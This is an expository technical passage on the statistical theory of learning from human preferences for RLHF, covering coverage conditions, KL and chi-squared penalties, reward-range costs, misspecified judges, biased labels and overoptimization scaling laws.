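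The reference vector v is needed because comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight, and with v = 0 the coverage coefficient of either action is infinite. With v = (1, 0), the coefficient is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Without the deduction, v does not affect the choice of actions. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

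They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall of lower order than Λ√(d/n) across all problems whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ, provided n is large enough. This lower bound matches Theorem 3.2 in its dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size. It does not settle whether the factor 1/γ is necessary, because the hard problems in the proof have features and weights of length at most 1, for which 1/γ is below 10.

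### Rankings of several responses

Labellers often rank K responses at once, and a designer can fit a model to these rankings in two ways. One is to maximise the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is to split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were independent. This ignores some dependence, since a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has already placed A above C. The estimate is still consistent, because under the Plackett–Luce model each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model.

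Zhu and colleagues prove that both fits converge, and that either leads to a good policy when combined with pessimism. With enough data, fitting the full ranking by maximum likelihood is more accurate than splitting it into pairs, because it has the smaller asymptotic variance. Its finite-sample bound has an extra factor of K², or 81 for K = 9, which they attribute to loose analysis. In simulations with random three-dimensional features, the full-ranking fit had the smaller error as n grew, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4. This advantage depends on people ranking as the Plackett–Luce model describes.

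### Whole trajectories and single steps

When the judge compares trajectories of H steps, xᵢ becomes the difference between two summed feature vectors. If the learner knows the transitions, the same argument still works. But the curvature constant grows, because total scores can now differ by as much as 2HLB. With LB = 0.5, the constant is about 5 for a single step and about 22,000 for ten steps.

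*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended pessimism to unknown transitions and to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks. Its confidence set contains every reward function that makes the observed answers nearly as probable as the best-fitting one does. The learner picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. If that reference is the distribution that generated the data, the new policy is, with high probability, at least as good on average as the behaviour in the dataset. For linear rewards, the guarantee matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The planning step is computationally hard in general.

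Trajectory-level coverage is a stronger requirement than step-level coverage. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks the right one of two actions half the time at each of 20 steps. The best policy takes the right action only twice as often at any one step, but it produces the fully correct trajectory about a million times as often. Zhan and colleagues proved that step-level coverage is not enough in their setting. Even when rewards are sums over steps, the error can stay above a constant for every sample size. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper with a more practical algorithm, still assumes trajectory-level coverage and cites this result as the reason.

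A two-step example shows why step-level coverage may not be enough to identify the best trajectory. The actions are left and right, and every trajectory in the dataset is either left-right or right-left, with each action appearing half the time at each step. Every trajectory in the data scores 1 if left is worth 1 and right 0 at both steps, and also if the values are reversed. In both cases the judge prefers either trajectory with probability 1/2, so no learner can tell whether left-left or right-right is best.

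The problem in this example is that the two steps are correlated. A policy that chose at random at each step would also produce left-left and right-right, and comparisons would soon separate them. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume data of this kind, where one policy whose choices depend only on the current state generates both trajectories in every pair. Zhan and colleagues measure coverage on only one of the two trajectories and let the other follow a separate distribution.

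Under their assumption, Ren and Xie proved that step-level coverage suffices for learning from preferences. The shortfall is of order

H²·√(C_sa/n)

times constants that depend on the link function. C_sa is the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the data policy take any action in any state. The learner's function classes must also contain the true rewards and be rich enough to represent each step of planning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a paper from 2025, had already shown that, under standard coverage, learning from outcomes is harder than learning from step-by-step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in H. Ren and Xie put a figure on the cost for numerical outcomes: a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, against a known lower bound of H³/ε² when it sees every step's reward. They have no matching lower bound for preferences, and since total scores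 can differ by up to H, the link-function constants may be large.

The result also depends on the score being a sum. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie show that the number of outcome-labelled trajectories needed can grow as 2^H. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 trajectories, because almost every trajectory in the data is a failure and little can be learned from failures.

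Step-level coverage is no easier to achieve than coverage of whole responses when each token (roughly, each word) a chatbot writes counts as a step. The state is the entire text so far, so the last state and action together contain the whole response. Covering every state-action pair then means covering every response the target policy might give.

### Does a KL penalty amount to pessimism?

Developers rarely compute confidence sets for neural networks, but they use the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis gives a reason for using it, because the penalty keeps the policy within the region the data covers, although their theorems do not include such a penalty.

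In the four-action example, suppose the reference policy π_ref picks each action with probability 1/4 and the single label is wrong. The KL-regularised policy is then proportional to e^(fitted score/β), where β = 1/η is the weight of the penalty. For every β, it picks action 1 more often than action 4 and action 2 more often than action 3, so at least half its probability goes to actions that lose 1 or more. Averaged over the label, the expected loss stays above 0.13 for large n, for any choice of β.

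Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion in general terms. Their bound for KL-regularised RLHF with linear rewards depends on the worst-covered direction in the data, whether or not that direction matters for the best policy. They state that poor coverage remains a problem under the KL penalty and that pessimism mitigates it.

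Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is the wrong shape. They assume that π_ref generated the responses in the dataset, and they measure coverage by

C^π = average of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over the responses a that π gives

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error of a reward model on π's responses is at most √C^π times its root-mean-square error on π_ref's responses. C^π thus measures how far accuracy on the data carries over to the new policy, and it equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref. C^π averages the ratio π/π_ref over π's responses, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, which grows far more slowly. If a policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the KL divergence is only about 1.06, but C^π is about 10,000. A dataset of 100,000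 comparisons would probably not contain that response.

Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces the largest factor by which the best policy can raise a response's probability. For rewards between 0 and R, the factor falls from e^(R/β) to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

The resulting algorithm, χPO, is a small change to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward. χPO adds the ratio π/π_ref to the logarithm and clips extreme values. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β, the policy χPO learns falls short of any comparator policy π⋆ by at most order √(C^π⋆/n), so the data need to cover only the comparator well. The best β depends on C^π⋆, which is unknown. If β is set without knowing it, the bound scales with C^π⋆ instead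 of its square root. The bound also includes a factor of e^(2R) and requires the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, they prove that no algorithm can succeed with coverage of a single policy alone.

A chi-squared penalty would also fail in the four-action example, because with a uniform π_ref it would favour action 1 over action 4. The guarantee for χPO does not apply there, since π_ref did not generate the data. Both penalties depend on how often responses occur, whereas the linear method of Zhu and colleagues can identify when an action absent from the data has a well-determined score. This requires knowing the right features, which is a strong assumption for a language model. When the features are unknown and the data come from π_ref, the chi-squared penalty is the better-supported substitute for pessimism.

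The KL penalty has a firmer justification when staying near π_ref is part of the goal. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measures success by the penalised objective. Under this measure, if ε is small and π_ref has good coverage, a learner that can collect new comparisons needs on the order of η/ε samples instead of 1/ε². Like the logarithmic regret bounds, this result does not cover the unpenalised reward.

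### Fine-tuned policies and nonlinear rewards

Zhu and colleagues note that their model differs from practice in another way besides its fixed features. Their policy maximises its pessimistic score, while developers fine-tune an existing policy by gradient steps, which may stop well short of the maximum.

Their extension to nonlinear rewards is also weak. If α₂ bounds the second derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters, the squared error bound gains a term of about α₂B²/γ, which does not shrink with n. Even for α₂ = 0.01, with the other limits set to 1, the bound on the error never falls below about 0.3. This floor seems to come from the proof method, since Zhan and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards goes to zero as n grows, as long as the reward class contains the true reward. If the class does not contain it, more data may not help. Nika and colleagues find that fitting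 a linear reward to a nonlinear true reward adds a constant error to RLHF.

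## What the bounds imply for the reliability of RLHF

A sub-optimality bound guarantees that, with high probability, the trained policy scores nearly as well as the best one. The score is whatever the theory assumes the labels express. If labellers prefer confident answers to correct ones, the score includes that preference, and a policy that meets the bound will give confident answers. The bound also applies to the average over prompts. A policy with a sub-optimality of 0.01 might lose 0.01 on every prompt, or 1 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest.

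Besides good coverage, even this guarantee requires scores within a limited range and judges who choose as the model describes and share the same objective. RLHF does not fit any of these conditions well, though theorists have partly addressed each one.

### The cost of a wide range of scores

The error bound of Zhu and colleagues is proportional to 1/(γ√n), where n is the number of comparisons and 1/γ is the curvature constant. Keeping the bound fixed therefore requires n to grow with the square of the constant. The constant is about 9.5 if scores can differ by at most 2, and about 150 if they can differ by up to 5. The wider range requires about 250 times as much data, or 2.5 million comparisons instead of 10,000.

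Wide gaps in reward between responses are common in chatbot training. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of questions with one correct answer, where a judge almost always prefers a right response to a wrong one.

One reply is that the constant is a worst case and many real pairs are close. Wang, Liu and Jin conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace it. Another reply is that a developer often needs only the order of two responses, and a wide gap makes the order easier to learn. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained small networks on synthetic scores. Ranking accuracy rose when they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, especially with little data. The exponential factor comes from measuring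 the size of a wide gap, which is much harder than detecting the gap.

The exponential sample complexity arises in practice when one response in each pair is always bad, the problem that Li and Yan found with a poor baseline. If the reference policy's response scores 0 and two candidates score 8 and 9, labelers prefer the reference response to them about 3.4 and 1.2 times in 10,000, respectively, so telling the candidates apart takes tens of thousands of labels. Comparing them with each other takes a few dozen. Several online methods draw one response of each pair from the reference policy, and Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential sample complexity is therefore a real limitation of those methods and not just a product of loose analysis.

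Their own algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent as the policy improves:

1. The reference policy serves as the first opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, the judge compares a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. After each label the learner refits its policy, with a bonus for policies that might have a high win rate against the opponent.
3. A random choice among the policies from these rounds becomes the next opponent, and the learner returns to step 2. It does this about R_max times, where R_max is the largest possible score gap.

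While the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. A learner that nearly matches this win rate must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount, so each stage raises the opponent's score by a constant. Once the opponent is good, a shortfall in win rate translates cheaply into a shortfall in score. If y⋆ is the best response and y scores at most 1 more than the opponent's response y′, then

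r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y⋆ ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)]

The conversion factor grows linearly with R_max, whereas it grew exponentially in the earlier analyses. Linear growth is possible because y⋆ is at least as good as y′, so y⋆ and y cannot both lie far out on the same flat end of the logistic curve.

SE-POPO needs on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² samples, up to logarithms. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than the square of the curvature constant only when scores can differ by more than about 6.6. For a range of 20, R_max⁷ is about 10⁹ and the squared curvature constant is about 10¹⁷. The method also requires fresh labels throughout training, so it does not help when the dataset is fixed. Its main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general models.

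In experiments, the gain was modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model as the judge. SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for a version of DPO that collects new labels but has no exploration bonus. A separate test better supports the argument about opponents. When one response in each pair came from the initial model, the trained model beat the initial model 89% of the time, but its rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds. Its rewards rose clearly when both responses came from the current policy.

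### When judges do not follow the model

The bounds assume a known link function, and an example from Wang, Liu and Jin shows why. Suppose the learner knows exactly how often a judge prefers one outcome to another: outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with probability 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with probability 0.903. Two explanations fit these numbers:

| Link function | Score of outcome 1 | Score of outcome 2 | Score of outcome 3 | Value of the gamble |
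|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Piecewise linear | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

The learner must choose between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 with probability 0.39. The certain outcome is better under the logistic link, but the gamble is better under the other link. (The paper swaps the gamble's two probabilities, which would make the certain outcome better under both links.) Assuming the wrong link does little harm here, since the two links disagree only when the chance of outcome 1 is between about 0.60 and 0.62.

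A link function without a lower bound on its slope can lead to a larger mistake. Suppose the judge never errs, always preferring outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. The scores (0.5, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −0.5) both fit these preferences. An even gamble between outcomes 1 and 3 is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, while outcome 2 is worth 0 under both. No number of labels can rule out the wrong choice, which loses a sixth of the range of scores.

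Both examples depend on a choice with uncertain outcomes. A chatbot that answers a single prompt needs only the ranking of the responses, because it can give the one ranked first. The sizes of the differences in reward matter again under a KL penalty, which balances extra reward against distance from the reference policy, and in longer conversations, where the user's next message is uncertain.

Sometimes no scores fit people's preferences, because those preferences can be circular. Wang, Liu and Jin then aim for the von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly a random one, that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Such a policy always exists. If three responses beat one another in a circle by equal margins, the von Neumann winner gives each of them a third of the time. In many settings, a learner can find an approximate von Neumann winner with a number of comparisons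 that grows as 1/ε². The guarantee covers only how often the policy wins, so a policy that usually wins by a little can still lose badly the rest of the time.

Developers mostly fit a Bradley–Terry model whether or not people's preferences follow it. Pukdee and colleagues showed that when they don't, a fit with enough data and a flexible enough score function approaches the Bradley–Terry preferences closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects.

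Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data contain almost no comparisons of A with C, the fit ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not correct the error.

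In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues increased the data from 128 comparisons to 131,072. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. When it was false, the error fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6, even though the fitted scores kept approaching their target.

They also give a condition under which the model is safe, which is that the data-generating process draws the winning and losing responses to each prompt independently. A dataset in which the winner is an edited version of the loser breaks this condition, so the model may not be safe to use on it. The condition is hard to test on text.

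The choice of pairs also affects accuracy on new data. Pukdee and colleagues fitted linear reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Models trained on two safety datasets, which covered the test comparisons poorly, ranked 74% to 75% of pairs correctly. Models trained on a third dataset, which had much better coverage but smaller score gaps, reached 78%. Models trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82%.

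### Labels from several imperfect sources

Labels usually come from many people, and sometimes from other models, whose biases differ. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much bias a learner can tolerate. In each of T episodes, m sources each compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's preference probability may differ from an ideal judge's, but its deviations total at most ω over all episodes. Regret here is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference policy.

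With m feedback sources and known transitions, one algorithm has regret of order √(T/m) + ω, ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(T/m) and ω. Adding sources averages out random noise but need not reduce shared bias.

A simple case shows why the ω term in the regret is unavoidable. Suppose one action beats the reference policy with probability ½ + ω/T and another with probability ½. The sources can stay within their budget while labelling both at random, so the learner cannot tell which action is better. It picks the worse one in about half the episodes, for a total regret of about ω/2.

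With 10,000 episodes and four sources, √(T/m) is 50, so bias matters as much as noise once ω reaches 50, an average deviation of only half a percentage point per episode. If the average deviation stays at 5 percentage points, ω grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls much below that level, however long it runs. But apart from the omitted factors, the regret caused by bias need not be much larger than the bias itself.

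A learner that ignores bias in the labels can do far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic algorithm that treats the average label as unbiased has regret of order ω√T, capped at T. With T = 10,000 and ω = 50, this is 5,000, compared with about 100 for their method. Their method gives less weight to comparisons the learner was still very uncertain about, so that a few biased labels in a rarely explored direction cannot dominate the fit.

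The designer has to supply an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher. When the transitions are unknown, the regret bound includes an additional term that extra sources do not reduce, since they all judge the same trajectories. The analysis also treats every disagreement as an error relative to one ideal judge. If labellers have different but legitimate values, the theory does not specify whose preferences should define that judge.

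### Overoptimization and the value of more data

These bounds predict trouble when a learner optimises hard against an imperfect reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people and training proxy reward models on its labels. As reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

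R(d) = d(α − β log d)

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, but it brought no measurable improvement in gold reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. If a learner has M comparisons and its policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, its gain in true reward grows as √min(log M, K).

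They derive the law from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward. Any learner's average gain over it then satisfies

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of these. On average, the best of N normal draws with standard deviation s exceeds the mean by no more than s√(2 log N). The limit on K has a similar explanation, because moving a distance K from the reference policy improves on it about as much as choosing the best of e^K samples.

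The bound holds for every way of fitting a reward. Aouad and colleagues show that it is nearly attainable by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses and picking the best suitable one. This method comes within a factor of √2 of the bound when M and K are large. The result also holds for noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

Their construction scores each response by its expected reward given the labels. With this proxy, increasing K never reduces the expected gain, so the model explains why gains level off but not why they fall. Gains fall only when the proxy overrates poorly covered responses, as maximum likelihood did in the four-action example.

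Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard in their experiments. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding prompts as the dataset grew. Then they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxy to pick the best of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of N. They repeated the test with a reweighting of the responses that approximates ideal KL-regularised training.

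A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when they did. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N selection, R² was 0.992 for a line in √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. The data show that returns diminish sharply, but they are weaker evidence for the √log M formula.

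If data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 multiplies the predicted gain by √(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √1.5, an increase of about 22%. This estimate leaves out p and the intercept of the fitted line, and it extends the law beyond the largest dataset in the experiments. The law also suggests that K, the KL budget for optimisation, should grow roughly as log(pM), so a hundred times more data justifies adding only about 4.6 to it, whatever the value of p.

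The evidence has other limits. The gold standard was a model, the experiments trained no policies, and the choice of the best N used the gold reward, which a developer would not have. In the theory, the learner gains only from responses that appear in its comparisons, but every test response in the experiment was new, so the proxies had to generalise from features that responses share. The theory represents generalisation only through p, and the close fit does not show that its explanation is right.

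A gain that grows as √log M is consistent with the bound of Zhu and colleagues, in which sub-optimality shrinks as 1/√n, because the two results measure different things. Zhu and colleagues fix the number of features and measure the gap to a best policy that the data cover well, so each comparison improves the same few estimates. Aouad and colleagues measure the gain over a reference policy while the pool of responses that the learner knows about keeps growing.

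Suppose a learner has the exact rewards of 100 responses, and these rewards are normally distributed. Its gap to the best response is zero because it can pick that response, and its gain over a random choice is about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10,000 responses the gap is still zero, but the average gain rises only to about 3.9. More data can quickly bring a policy close to the best behaviour that the data cover, but that best behaviour improves slowly.
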